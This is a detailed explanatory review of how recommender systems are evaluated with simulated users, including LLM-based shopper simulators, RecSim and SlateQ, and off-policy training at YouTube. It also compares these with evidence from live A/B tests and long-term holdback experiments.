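Every published comparison between simulation and live use at YouTube Music concerns the onboarding session. The tables show how many artists people saw and selected, but not whether they enjoyed the music afterwards. The simulator can send simulated users to the homepage to collect recommendations, but the team reports no forecast of listening or return visits.

More selections don't necessarily lead to better recommendations. The service may learn less from ten similar metal bands than from six artists in different genres. Meshi and colleagues found signs of this in an earlier live test that compared a policy that included coverage with one that used only pCTR. Selections rose by 1.24%, but the interval, from −0.32% to +2.80%, included zero. The range of music people selected rose by 12.3%, with an interval from 11.5% to 13.2%.

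The number of people who used the service on the first day after onboarding also rose, by 0.3%, with an interval from 0.04% to 0.55%. Meshi and colleagues give this as one example of better early recommendations but don't list the other measures they checked, so the evidence is modest. It is also the only result from either study that covers any time after the onboarding session, and it covers only one day.

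## Checking simulated users built on language models against live results

YouTube Music's simulated users could select an artist, skip one or stop, and were built on networks trained on logs from a single screen. Many newer simulators instead use a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots. A language model can process a product's title or a screenshot, so it can respond to products and pages that aren't in the logs. That could make it better at predicting responses to a new policy, where earlier simulators were weakest, but few teams have checked whether it does.

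### How a language model plays a shopper

Zhao and colleagues built the UserArena benchmark from 64,729 real shopping sessions. Before each action, the model receives a prompt containing:

- an instruction to act as a real shopper
- a real user's profile, with up to 20 recent purchases and 20 recent clicks
- the latest actions in the session
- the current page, as text or as text with a screenshot
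- the actions available on that page

The model replies with a short reason and one action, such as scrolling, opening a product or adding it to the cart. The software then updates the page and sends a new prompt, and this repeats until the model ends the session or reaches the limit of 31 actions. The simulated shopper can open products that the real one ignored, because the team rebuilt the product pages as well as the feed.

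The history in the prompt strongly affects how accurately a language model predicts people's behaviour. In *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to predict how people would respond to adverts on Tencent's platform. Its weighted F1, a score that penalises both missed and false predictions, rose from 38% without any history to 59% with each person's past responses to adverts. Adding their activity elsewhere on the platform raised the score only to 60%.

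A simulated user that relies on prompting alone often engages with items too readily. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured an add-to-cart rate of 80% for one such simulator, RecAgent, compared with 16% for real shoppers, in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*. One remedy is to tell the model to be picky. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) uses three levels of pickiness, based on the average rating each real person gives. Other teams train the model on logged sessions, either by making it copy each action or by rewarding behaviour that resembles that of real users.

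The reasons these models give for their actions are less trustworthy than the actions, because shopping logs record what people did but not why. The Tencent team had a larger model write the reasoning for its training examples. When that model predicted the wrong action, the team told it the right one and asked it to try again. Zhao and colleagues also used a large model to write a reason for each recorded action. A simulated shopper trained this way may give a convincing reason for skipping a product without revealing anything about why people skip it.

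### What the usual tests measure

The most common test gives the simulator the first part of a real session and checks whether it predicts what the person did next. On one set of shopping sessions, *AlignUSER* predicted the exact action 51% of the time, compared with 22% for the general-purpose model GPT-4.1. Another test lets the simulator run whole sessions and compares its average behaviour with that of real users. Some teams also ask people, or another language model, whether a session looks human.

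A simulator can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Tang and colleagues built a simulator called RecVerse, which works from screenshots and records what the shopper seems to want. Another simulator, Agent4Rec, had a higher hit rate on the products that real users had chosen (17% compared with RecVerse's 10%). But it achieved this by interacting with far too many products, and its purchase rate was more than twice the real one. RecVerse's settings involve a similar trade-off. When the team put a thousand times more weight on choosing the right kind of product, the hit rate doubled, but the error in average session length grew from 0.3 actions to 2.8.

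None of these tests measures what matters in comparing policies, which is how much behaviour changes when the policy does. If the simulator's click rate is wrong by some amount under each policy, then

simulated effect = live effect + (error under new policy − error under old policy)

Equal errors cancel out, however large they are. In this invented example, each simulator predicts the click rate under two policies:

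| | Old policy | New policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 5.0% | 5.5% | +0.5 points |
| Simulator A | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0 |
| Simulator B | 9.0% | 9.5% | +0.5 points |

Simulator A's average click rate is much closer to real people's than Simulator B's, but it doesn't change at all under the new policy. Simulator B clicks nearly twice as often as real people, yet it predicts the policy's effect exactly. Prompting a model to be pickier could correct B's average, but it wouldn't make A's clicks reflect which page people prefer.

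### Replaying a live test

A large Asian shopping platform had already compared two ranking policies in a live test. Zhao and colleagues ran the same two policies on 10,000 simulated users, 5,000 for each policy, with a fixed catalogue of products. They measured clicks divided by the number of times products appeared on screen, and calculated an effect ratio for each simulator, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

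Five of the eight simulators had gone through training on shopping sessions, and all five used the same small language model, Qwen3.5-2B. One of them, On-Policy Trajectory Distillation (OPTD), was the team's own. It trains a "student" with help from a frozen "teacher":

1. A large language model reads a complete logged session and summarises what the shopper seemed to want, leaving out specific products and actions.
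2. The student sees one page from the session and writes a response.
3. The teacher sees the same page and the summary. At each point in the student's response, it calculates how likely every possible next piece of text is.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with a smaller pull towards what the shopper really did.

The summary draws on pages the shopper hadn't reached yet, so the team limits how much it can change the target the teacher gives the student. For example, if the teacher predicted a 20% chance of a click without the summary and 60% with it, the student's target could rise only to about 28%. This procedure trains the student to imitate shoppers and doesn't reward it for responding correctly to a new ranking policy, so any ability to do so would be a by-product.

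The next table combines the effect ratios with results from the team's separate tests on single sessions. The click-rate error is the difference between simulated and real clicks per action on the product feed. Accuracy is the share of next actions predicted exactly, averaged across action types, excluding scrolling.

| Simulator | Click-rate error | Session-length error (actions) | Next-action accuracy | Effect ratio |
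|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 0.003 | 1.72 | 32% | 0.713 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.023 | 2.86 | 31% | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.028 | 3.72 | 19% | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 0.105 | 6.47 | 25% | 0.020 |
| STA | 0.108 | 1.77 | 29% | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, untuned | | | | 0.004 |
| GPT-6-Sol | | | | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | | | | 2.154 |

Customer-R1 had the second-lowest click-rate error of all the simulators in the single-session test, and its accuracy was within about a point of OPTD's. But it reproduced only 19% of the policy effect, while STA reproduced 30% with a click-rate error almost five times as large. Part of this mismatch may arise because one rate counts clicks per action and the other counts clicks per product shown. Even so, ranking the five trained simulators by click-rate error would have put STA last, although it was the second best at predicting the effect.

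A simulator called A/B Agent had an even less meaningful average. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) introduced it for A/B testing in a sandbox, an artificial copy of a shopping platform. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.5-2B, it produced a usable action at only 41% of the steps in real sessions, and its own sessions were off by nearly ten actions on average. Its click-rate error was still only 0.029, about the same as Shop-R1's. (The small model may be to blame for the unusable actions. The team left A/B Agent out of the policy comparison.)

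Other kinds of resemblance were a better guide. The five trained simulators fall in the same order whether they are ranked by effect ratio, by session-length error, or by how well they reproduce differences between groups of shoppers, such as frequent and occasional visitors. The match with group differences makes some sense, because a simulator has to respond to its inputs to behave differently for different people. But the team reported eight measures of behaviour, which makes a match by chance more likely, and neither match is exact in the team's tests on repeated visits by the same person. The rankings are also little help in judging how much of the effect a simulator reproduces. STA's session-length error was almost identical to OPTD's, but STA reproduced less than half as much of the effect.

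### Too little response or too much

All the trained simulators underestimated the policy effect, while OpenAI's two general-purpose models overestimated it. GPT-6-Sol was closer to the live result than every trained simulator except OPTD. The trained simulators all ran on a much smaller model, so this isn't a fair comparison of training and prompting. But the results do show that training on shoppers' sessions doesn't guarantee a realistic response to a new policy.

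Zhao and colleagues score each simulator by the distance between its effect ratio and 1. If a simulator gets the direction right, its penalty for underestimating the effect can't exceed 1, even if it hardly responds, but its penalty for overestimating has no limit. GPT-6-Luna, which predicted roughly twice the actual effect, therefore ranks below the untuned model, which predicted almost no effect. A company deciding whether to run a live test would probably find Luna's prediction more useful.

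One pair of policies can't show whether Luna doubles every effect, which the company could correct by halving its predictions. The next pair might produce a ratio of 0.5 or −1. OPTD's 0.713 might also change with another pair.

The table of effect ratios has no confidence intervals, and the paper doesn't give the size of the live effect, the number of people in the live test or the length of its observation window. OPTD's lead could therefore be due to chance, depending on the size of the live effect. Suppose each simulated user sees 50 products and clicks on about 5% of them, and every view is independent. The simulated effect then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12 percentage points. If the live effect were 1 point, the margin on the effect ratio would be about 0.12 and OPTD's lead would be clear. But the margin would grow to about 1.2 if the live effect were only 0.1 points, and the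 difference between 0.713 and 0.020 could easily be luck.

The team could have reduced this noise by running all 10,000 simulated users under both policies, which would have removed the chance differences between the two groups of 5,000. A simulated user can repeat the same visit under each policy, which is hard to arrange with real shoppers in a live test.

The team also ran the simulations after the live result already existed, so they were not forecasting it. Zhao and colleagues were comparing their own method with competing methods they had adapted themselves, and they don't say whether they had looked at the live effect while developing their method. An independent group could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the released code on new policy pairs, if a platform supplied the policies and the live results.

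### Fifty-five past tests on a food platform

Checking a simulator against many live tests is more informative than checking it against one. Bougie and Watanabe, who work at Woven by Toyota, checked their simulator, SimUSER, against 55 past A/B tests of food recommendations. They simulated the competing strategies and estimated the average number of pages people would visit. SimUSER's estimates had a higher rank correlation with the real results than those of RecAgent or Agent4Rec. AlignUSER, which Bougie and Watanabe later developed with other colleagues, did better still on what appear to be the same 55 tests. That improvement is less convincing because the developers had already seen how SimUSER performed on those tests.

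AlignUSER's success there is compatible with its effect ratio of 0.020 in UserArena, because a rank correlation does not measure the size of effects. Zhao and colleagues also ran their version on a small model and a different kind of platform.

But a high correlation might not mean that a simulator can predict which strategy will win a test. *AlignUSER* describes a correlation between simulated and real outcomes across the tests, and average engagement may differ much more between tests than between strategies within a test. Suppose that in three tests of two strategies each, real users visit 3.0 and 3.2 pages in the first, 6.0 and 6.3 in the second, and 9.0 and 9.4 in the third. A simulator that swaps the two numbers in every test gets every winner wrong, yet its Spearman correlation with the real results is 0.83. Correlating the differences between strategies within each test would avoid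 this problem.

### Tuning a recommender on simulated people

*SimUSER* also contains the closest thing to a live test of a recommender tuned on language-model users. Bougie and Watanabe chose one set of parameters using their simulated users and another using nDCG, a standard measure of how near the top a list places relevant items. They reported "online performance" for both and for the original system. The share of items viewed was 0.521 for the original, 0.535 with the nDCG settings and 0.561 with the SimUSER settings. People left after an average of 3.21, 3.26 and 3.87 pages respectively.

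A 20% increase in pages visited would be remarkable, but the evidence for it is thin. The team reports no sample size, duration or confidence intervals. It says it used the same dataset as for the 55 past tests, so it's unclear whether anyone ran a new live test. The table also includes a satisfaction score. In the paper's simulations, that score comes from interviewing the simulated users as they leave, and it's unclear how the team got one from real customers. All five figures for the original system are within 1.5% of those that simulated film viewers produced for one of the paper's test recommenders. Even if that is a coincidence, these results aren't good evidence that the tuning worked on real people.

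Other papers use live-testing terms for experiments that involve no real users. *Beyond Relevance* (2025) reports a "simulated A/B test" in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared two sets of recommendations for each simulated user and chose the more appealing one. Real A/B tests show each person one version and record what they do, which often differs from what they would say they prefer. Chen and colleagues at Tencent are more careful with their terms, and leave the screening of strategies before live A/B tests to future work. They also warn that companies could use an accurate simulator to develop overly aggressive targeting.

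*SR-Agent* (2026) uses a language model more narrowly, to find faults in a shopping platform's recommendation lists from the customer's point of view. The model cites evidence for each fault, and the system uses these cases to refine how it adjusts the final ranking. This task is less demanding than forecasting, since staff can check an individual fault by looking at the list.

### Training a recommender against a language model

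Several groups are working on recommenders that learn from users simulated by language models. Researchers at Meta have proposed RecoWorld, a simulated environment for recommenders that pursue a goal through a series of decisions. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) first trains a policy entirely on a language model's responses. It then adapts the policy "online", either by training it further or by freezing it and combining it with a second policy that keeps learning. "Online" here means the policy learns as it interacts, though not necessarily with real customers.

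*SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a shopping assistant that searches a catalogue, asks questions and revises its suggestions after a rejection. The simulated user judges each suggestion against a stated need, such as a product with certain features. On two collections of shopping queries, training raised the assistant's nDCG from 32.2% to 35.4% on one and from 22.9% to 24.7% on the other. These are gains on fixed benchmarks, so they don't show whether real shoppers would be happier with the assistant. In one version, the same model plays both the assistant and the user. This removes the need for a separate simulator, but if the model misinterprets what a shopper needs, it may make a wrong suggestion as the assistant and then accept it as the user.

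A search of research preprints found no clear case of a company training a recommender on users simulated by language models and publishing results from a live test. The search didn't cover news reports or company blogs, so such a test may exist. Kuaishou's live results for OneRec don't count, because OneRec's reward models score recommendations without simulating a user.

The effect ratios in UserArena don't show how well a policy trained in its simulators would perform with live users, because nobody trained one. A ratio of 2 would do no harm in training if it were the same for every pair of policies, since the policy with the highest simulated score would still be the best. A simulator with a ratio of 1 for one pair could be much worse if it exaggerated the benefits of other policies, because training would steer towards those.

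## Methods tried in simulation and policies trained on logs at YouTube

Two teams at Google tested reinforcement learning methods on simulated problems and then applied them to YouTube. They trained the live policies on logs of real viewers, so only the learning methods carried over from simulation.

### Simulated users written by hand

The team that developed one of these methods, SlateQ, also released software for building simulated users. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RecSim*, describe it as a platform for creating simulated environments that reflect particular aspects of user behaviour. A designer specifies:

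- the items, including their topics, lengths and quality
- the user's state, such as interests, satisfaction and remaining time
- a choice model, which gives the probability that the user picks each item from a list
- a transition model, which changes the user's state after each pick

The designer also decides what users and the recommender can each observe. For example, users might learn how good a video is only after watching it, and the recommender might have to infer users' interests from their clicks.

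A designer needs no data to write a rule that interest in a topic grows after each video, or to choose how fast it grows. Yu and colleagues criticized Virtual Taobao for having no concrete items. They preferred RecSim in that respect but found its users and items too simple. They also noted that accurate starting distributions are hard to choose without enough data.

The developers wrote in the *RecSim* paper that they wanted a controlled setting for comparing methods and did not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in simulation, so accuracy was not their aim. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues for this approach on the grounds that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, so it can be more useful to design artificial users who reveal how a recommender behaves in extreme cases.

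But the simulation designer's choices can determine how much planning ahead helps. In one of the *RecSim* paper's examples, the recommender has to discover each user's hidden interests. A greedy policy uses information about how users choose and what the average user likes, and always recommends the item most likely to get an immediate click. Another policy, UCB1, also tries topics whose appeal to the user is uncertain. When topics strongly affected users' choices, UCB1's click rate was 43% higher than the greedy policy's (25.17% against 17.56%). When topics mattered less, it was only 2% higher (9.76% against 9.59%). The simulation can't show which setting is closer to a real service.

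The next version, *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), can use logs to help with that. Designers can write the general form of a rule and estimate its numbers from data. For instance, a designer might assume that watching a video raises a user's interest by some fraction of its distance from the maximum, and estimate that fraction from logs. Mladenov and Hsu (2021) say in a blog post, *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG*, that only calibration to observed data can make a simulator realistic enough to bridge the gap to real systems. Hsu and colleagues later fitted their simulated YouTube Music users to logs.

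RecSim NG can also simulate the people who make the content. In a simplified example from the blog post, users have fixed interests, and a myopic policy always shows them the items that match those interests best. Creators who do well early on make more items, which brings them still more users. The range of available items gradually narrows, leaving users worse off than under a policy that promotes neglected creators.

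### Working out the value of a list

YouTube's homepage shows a list of videos, which researchers call a slate. As with Spotify's playlists, there are too many possible slates to learn a long-term value for each, so SlateQ estimates the value of each video and combines the estimates.

Ie and colleagues make two assumptions. The viewer picks at most one video from a slate, and what happens afterwards depends only on that pick, not on the videos the viewer passed over. The value of a slate is then

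Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

where s is the viewer's state, A is the slate and the sum runs over the items i in it. P(i | s, A) is the probability that the viewer picks item i from this slate, and Q̄(s, i) is the item's long-term value if the viewer does pick it. The slate also includes an imaginary "nothing" item for viewers who pick none of the videos.

In the paper's example of why the probabilities matter, each item has an appeal score, and the chance of picking it is that score divided by the total for the slate.

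| Item | Appeal | Long-term value if picked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Video A | 2 | 0.8 |
| Video B | 1 | 1 |
| Video C | 1 | 1 |

If the slate contains A and B, the viewer picks A half the time and B a quarter of the time, so the slate is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65. If it contains B and C, the viewer picks each a third of the time, and the slate is worth about 0.67. Video A would be the best choice for a slate of one, but with two videos it takes too many clicks from B.

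A quick way to build a slate is to multiply each item's appeal by its value and take the items with the highest products. In this case, the "top-k" method chooses A first and misses the best pair, but it loses only 2.5% of the value. Ie and colleagues prove that it can do arbitrarily badly in other cases. They also give an exact method, but it takes more computation each time someone opens the page.

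To learn the item values, SlateQ moves its estimate for each picked item towards

r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) × Q̄(s′, j)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the viewer's next state and the sum runs over the next slate, A′. One version, SARSA, uses the next slate that the existing policy really showed. It learns how much each item is worth if the existing policy makes all later recommendations, and the new policy then favours the items with the highest values. Another version, Q-learning, assumes that the next slate will be the best possible one. A myopic policy would use r alone.

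### Interests that grow with use

The simulated users in the SlateQ experiments can see an item's topic before they choose it, but not its quality. Six of the 20 topics are good on average and 14 are poor. A user starts with 200 units of time, and an item of average quality uses 4. An item with a quality score of 1 uses about 2.9 units and one with a score of −1 uses about 5.1, so good items leave time for more items later in the session.

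A user's interest in a topic runs from −1 to 1. If it is 0.5, it has a 75% chance of rising and a 25% chance of falling after the user consumes an item on that topic. At −0.5, the chances are reversed. Interests therefore tend to move further from 0, although those that are already strong change less.

These rules create a conflict between short-term and long-term value. A myopic policy shows whatever the user is most likely to pick, even if the topic is poor and uses up the session's time. A policy that looks further ahead can repeatedly show good topics that the user mildly likes, until the user picks them more readily. This preference shift increases long-term value because the designers made consumption change users' interests and made good items extend the session. They chose these rules by hand, so the results don't show that YouTube's viewers respond the same way.

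### Getting the choice model wrong

Ie and colleagues compared the policies by their return, the total engagement per session. They also tested SlateQ on users who didn't follow its choice model. These users looked through the slate from the top, and their attention fell by 35% at each position, but SlateQ still used its original choice model to train and to build slates. In the table, the myopic and SARSA policies use the quick top-k method and the Q-learning policy uses exact slates.

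| Policy | Return with the assumed choice model | Return with a different choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | 159.9 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | 163.6 |
| SARSA | 168.4 | 166.8 |
| Q-learning | 174.6 | 167.6 |

SARSA beat the myopic policy by 1.3% when the choice model was right and by 2.0% when it was wrong, while Q-learning's advantage fell from 5.0% to 2.4%. Ie and colleagues suggest that Q-learning is more vulnerable to a wrong choice model because it uses the model to search for the best slate during training, whereas SARSA uses it only to calculate averages.

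This is useful evidence about robustness, but the test changed only how simulated users choose from a slate. Their interests still grew in the same way, and good items still extended the session. If real viewers' interests hardly changed, or good videos left them satisfied and ready to stop, the value of planning could be quite different.

The SARSA gains are also small compared with the variation between experiments. In a separate comparison with apparently the same settings, SARSA scored 170.7 instead of 168.4. That change is slightly larger than its original lead over the myopic policy. (The random policy scored 1.4 more as well, so some of the change affected both.)

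The separate comparison gives stronger support for breaking a slate's value into the values of its items. A version of Q-learning that treated each slate as a single action scored only 164.2. It had to learn values for 1,140 combinations of topics, and training took about six times as long.

The paper reports its gains in a way that can make them sound larger. It describes one Q-learning policy as offering a "105.6% greater improvement" than the myopic policy, based on their gains over random recommendations (9.17% and 4.46%). The Q-learning policy's return was 173.8, only 4.5% above the myopic policy's 166.3.

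### A long-term policy on YouTube's homepage

For the live test, Ie and colleagues trained SARSA on pairs of consecutive homepage visits by real viewers. They started from YouTube's existing ranking model, which scored several hundred candidate videos partly by their predicted immediate engagement. They replaced that prediction with SlateQ's estimate of long-term value and kept the other parts of the score.

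Visits can be hours or days apart, so the team discounted later engagement by elapsed time. If the discount factor were 0.9 per day, for example, a minute of viewing two days later would count as 0.81 minutes. The training data covered a limited number of days for each viewer, but the paper doesn't give the number.

The live policy inherited very little from the simulated users:

| | Simulation | YouTube |
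|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sessions with hand-written users | Logs of real viewers |
| Choice model | A formula the designers chose | Predicted click rates |
| Changes in interests | Hand-written rules | Whatever the logs contain |
| Slate | 3 of 10 candidates | Variable length, from hundreds of candidates |

The test ran for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's users. The control was the highly optimised production model, which had the same network structure and inputs, so this was a good test of the change from a myopic to a long-term objective. It was also a much stronger comparison than Taobao's.

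Viewers who received the long-term recommendations spent more time engaged per session. Ie and colleagues describe the gain as consistent and statistically significant, but they plot its size without stating a number in the text. An effect ratio would mean little anyway, because the simulated return and YouTube's viewing time measure different things.

The result supports using SARSA with long-term values learned from logs. It doesn't confirm the simulated ranking of methods, because the team tested only one long-term method live. In simulation, that method had tied for the smallest gain among the long-term methods, and versions of Q-learning had done best. The live test also can't isolate the benefit of SlateQ's formula, since it included no other long-term method and both policies built slates in the same quick way.

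The result also doesn't confirm the simulator's explanation of why planning helps. In simulation, the policy did better by steering users towards better topics and making their sessions last longer. The policy on YouTube may have found videos that lead to more viewing for some other reason, such as being the first in a series.

### Simulations without users

The other Google team was more doubtful about simulation. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) call it "non-viable" for generating realistic recommendation data. They used logs of what viewers did under several earlier recommenders to train a policy that picks candidate videos from a catalogue of millions.

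Their method builds on REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The difficulty is that logs contain more successes for videos that the old policies showed often. The team therefore multiplied the influence of each logged action by

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where π is the new policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and β is the behaviour policy's. If a video made up 1% of the old recommendations and would make up 3% of the new ones, each logged success with it counts three times. The correction resembles the one that Huang and colleagues applied to ratings before building a simulator, but here it adjusts the policy's training directly.

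Chen and colleagues illustrated the correction with ten items that had fixed rewards from 1 to 10. The behaviour policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the learned policy ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It picks the best item 4.5% of the time and earns an average reward of 5.5, the same as random choice. With the correction, it learns to pick the best item every time and earns 10.

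A second illustration addressed the fact that YouTube recommends several videos at once. This time there were two good items, with rewards of 10 and 9, and eight items with a reward of 1. The ordinary correction put almost all of the probability on the best item, which is a poor way to fill two places. The team's "top-K" correction, which is unrelated to SlateQ's top-k method for building slates, multiplies the update by

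K × (1 − π)^(K−1)

where K is the number of items the policy picks. If K is 2, the multiplier is close to 2 for an item with almost no probability and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 1. Training therefore stops pushing up an item that is already likely to appear, which leaves room for others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reads the resulting split between the two good items as roughly 60% to 40%.

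In these simulations, the rewards are the same for everyone and a recommendation has no effect on what happens next, so the simulations don't model users in any meaningful sense. They show that the corrections do what the mathematics implies, but they don't predict anything about viewers.

### What changed for viewers

Chen and colleagues tested each addition to their recommender in turn. "Exploratory data" in the table comes from users who received partly random recommendations, so the policy was also trained on some videos it would not otherwise have recommended.

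| Addition | Control | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory data | Policy without it | +0.07% | Not stated |
| Ordinary correction | Policy without it | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | Ordinary correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The ordinary correction changed the recommendations much as the first illustration suggested, nearly tripling the share of candidates from outside the items the old policy chose most often. But it did not detectably change viewing time, even though it had raised the average reward from 5.5 to 10 in the illustration. This may be because the policy only supplied candidates, which a separate model ranked together with those from many other sources before viewers saw any.

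Chen and colleagues interpret the extra videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment. That is hard to reconcile with the top-K result, which they also count as an improvement even though people watched slightly fewer videos. More clicks with no increase in viewing time could also mean that people stopped watching videos sooner.

The evidence for the top-K correction is better because a later test reversed the change. After the policy with K = 16 had become the production system, switching back to K = 1, which is the same as the ordinary correction, reduced viewing time by 0.66%. The benefit was roughly the same size in both tests. The gains in the table shouldn't be added together because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, each improved policy became the control for the next test.

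A policy trained on logs can exploit chance results in the data, much as a policy trained in a simulator can exploit errors in the model of users. If the old policy almost never showed a video, one lucky success with it can receive a very large weight. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that the policy could have learned too much from a few logged actions that happened to earn high rewards.

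In this project, "long-term" meant the next 4 to 10 hours. The reward added up a viewer's activity over that period, so a policy could learn that one video leads to more viewing the same evening, but it received no credit for bringing someone back the following week. SlateQ's objective covered visits on different days, though neither project optimised for effects over months.

### Later work with logs and simulation

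Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, trained a recommender to avoid items that people had reacted negatively to and tested the change on live users at Google. They also used simulation to compare what the recommender would show after different user actions. Because this measured the recommender's behavior, it didn't require a model of how people respond to recommendations.

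Training on logs gets harder as the horizon grows. The new policy may differ from the old one at every step, and an exact correction multiplies together the ratios of their action probabilities. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to take each of four logged actions, the sequence gets a weight of 81. Chen and colleagues kept only the weight for the current step, which made training more stable but slightly biased. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead multiplies the weights over several steps. Its recommender also learns only from sequences collected under another policy.

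## Measuring effects that outlast a usual live test

Several published cases are reported to improve long-term value, but their live tests were short or of unstated length. The table shows how long each test ran and its longest-term outcome.

| Live test | Role of simulation | Length | Longest-range outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | Trained the policy | Not stated | Purchases and revenue during the test |
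| DiDi, 2019 | Trained the policy | Not stated | Orders and income during the test |
| DiDi, 2023 (Sim2Rec) | Trained the policy | 7 days | Average daily reward |
| Spotify | Trained the policy | 1 week | Listening within a session |
| YouTube (SlateQ) | Compared learning methods | 3 weeks | Engagement time per session |
| YouTube Music | Assessed finished policies | One onboarding session per user | Artists selected in that session |

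These lengths are normal for the industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It puts a typical test at three days to three months, and cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less. Companies care more about results over a quarter or a year, but a large platform runs at least 10,000 tests a year and can't wait that long for each one.

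### Training for the long term and measuring it

When a paper describes a policy as "long-term", it usually means the training objective. The live test may still measure only short-term effects.

In Sim2Rec, Chen and colleagues define drivers' long-term engagement as the sum of their daily rewards and leave out delayed outcomes to simplify the problem. With their listed horizon of 30 days and discount factor of 0.9 per day, the first seven days carry about 54% of the total weight. The seven-day live test therefore covered about half of the weighted reward period for a programme recommended on the first day of the test, and about a tenth for one recommended on the last day. SlateQ also gave credit for later visits, but its published outcome is engagement during the three-week test.

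A test at Meta matched the two periods better. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a system in which bidders compete to have their items recommended. They changed each item's score to

score = (1 − α) × f + α × Q

where f is the existing auction score and Q is the estimated number of conversions over roughly the next two weeks if the existing policy makes all later recommendations. A conversion is whatever the bidder wants from the user, such as a purchase or a subscription. The team set α to 0.96, which sounds like a drastic change, but the two quantities are on very different scales. Q contributed less than 8% of the final score.

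The test ran for six weeks with about 40 million users in each group. The new policy increased conversions by 4 to 10%, while the number of recommendations shown stayed about the same. For recommendations made in the first four weeks, the full two-week horizon fell within the test, so it could measure the kind of gain the policy was meant to produce. It couldn't show whether people were more likely to keep using the service months later. The published error bars show how much the change varied between bidders, not a confidence interval for the average.

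Meta's result doesn't show that a policy can transfer from simulated users to real ones, because Xu and colleagues trained their policy on records of real users and added new data every day. They say they had no user simulator to test policies on.

### What can change after the first weeks

People sometimes respond to a change because it is new. When Pinterest tested badges that draw attention to something new in the app, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe considered such novelty effects common but disagreed about how often these effects change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data.

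People also learn how far they can trust a service. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, users worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that these extra queries can raise a search engine's query share in the short term. A recommender could have a similar problem if its metric counts the extra scrolling of someone who can't find anything good.

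A short test can even get the direction of a long-term effect wrong. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a YouTube change that ranked trashy, sensational videos lower. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. The SlateQ test also lasted three weeks.

Such reversals seem to be rare. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Workshop participants suspected that reversals are overrepresented in the public literature because they make better stories. But they agreed that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. That is a concern for policies trained on clicks or viewing time, which may learn to show more clickbait.

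A more common problem is that the effect has the right sign but hasn't finished growing. Participants said that a ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. The next table assumes that the effect starts at zero and approaches its final size along an exponential curve.

| Test length | Share of final effect on last day | Average share over the test |
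|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 15% | 8% |
| 3 weeks | 38% | 21% |
| 6 weeks | 62% | 36% |
| 13 weeks | 88% | 58% |

If a policy eventually reduced the number of daily users by 1%, a one-week test would show an average loss of about 0.08%, which is easy to mistake for noise. In a YouTube test of more varied homepage recommendations, the number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the gain grew over more than four months.

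Short tests also contain too few occasional users. Someone who opens an app on one random day a month has less than a one in four chance of appearing in a one-week test. These users may be the most likely to leave, or the ones a better policy could win back.

Even a longer test can miss how sellers and creators respond to a policy. Suppose a new video policy hardly ever recommends small channels. If only 1% of viewers receive it, those channels lose almost none of their audience and carry on as before. After a full launch, they may stop making videos. A test that assigns viewers at random can't measure this, because both groups choose from the same videos and would both lose the work of any creator who left during the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) adds that an online marketplace can take a long time to settle after a change. A company could assign whole regions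 to each policy, as DiDi could have done with cities, but this works only where creators and viewers mostly stay within a region.

### Keeping some users on the old policy

The simplest way to measure a later effect is to launch the new policy but keep a random group of users on the old one. This group is called a holdback group, or holdout. Companies also use these terms for a group that has an existing feature removed.

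Facebook measured the long-term effects of the part of its ranking formula that penalises low-quality content. For a random group of users, it switched off several of these penalties, including those against clickbait and pages built mainly to show adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts and other items, so a one-month test would have supported removing the penalties. After two years, however, they were less active than other users.

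Sometimes an effect keeps the same direction but changes in size over time. In a 21-month experiment, the music service Pandora varied how many adverts people heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

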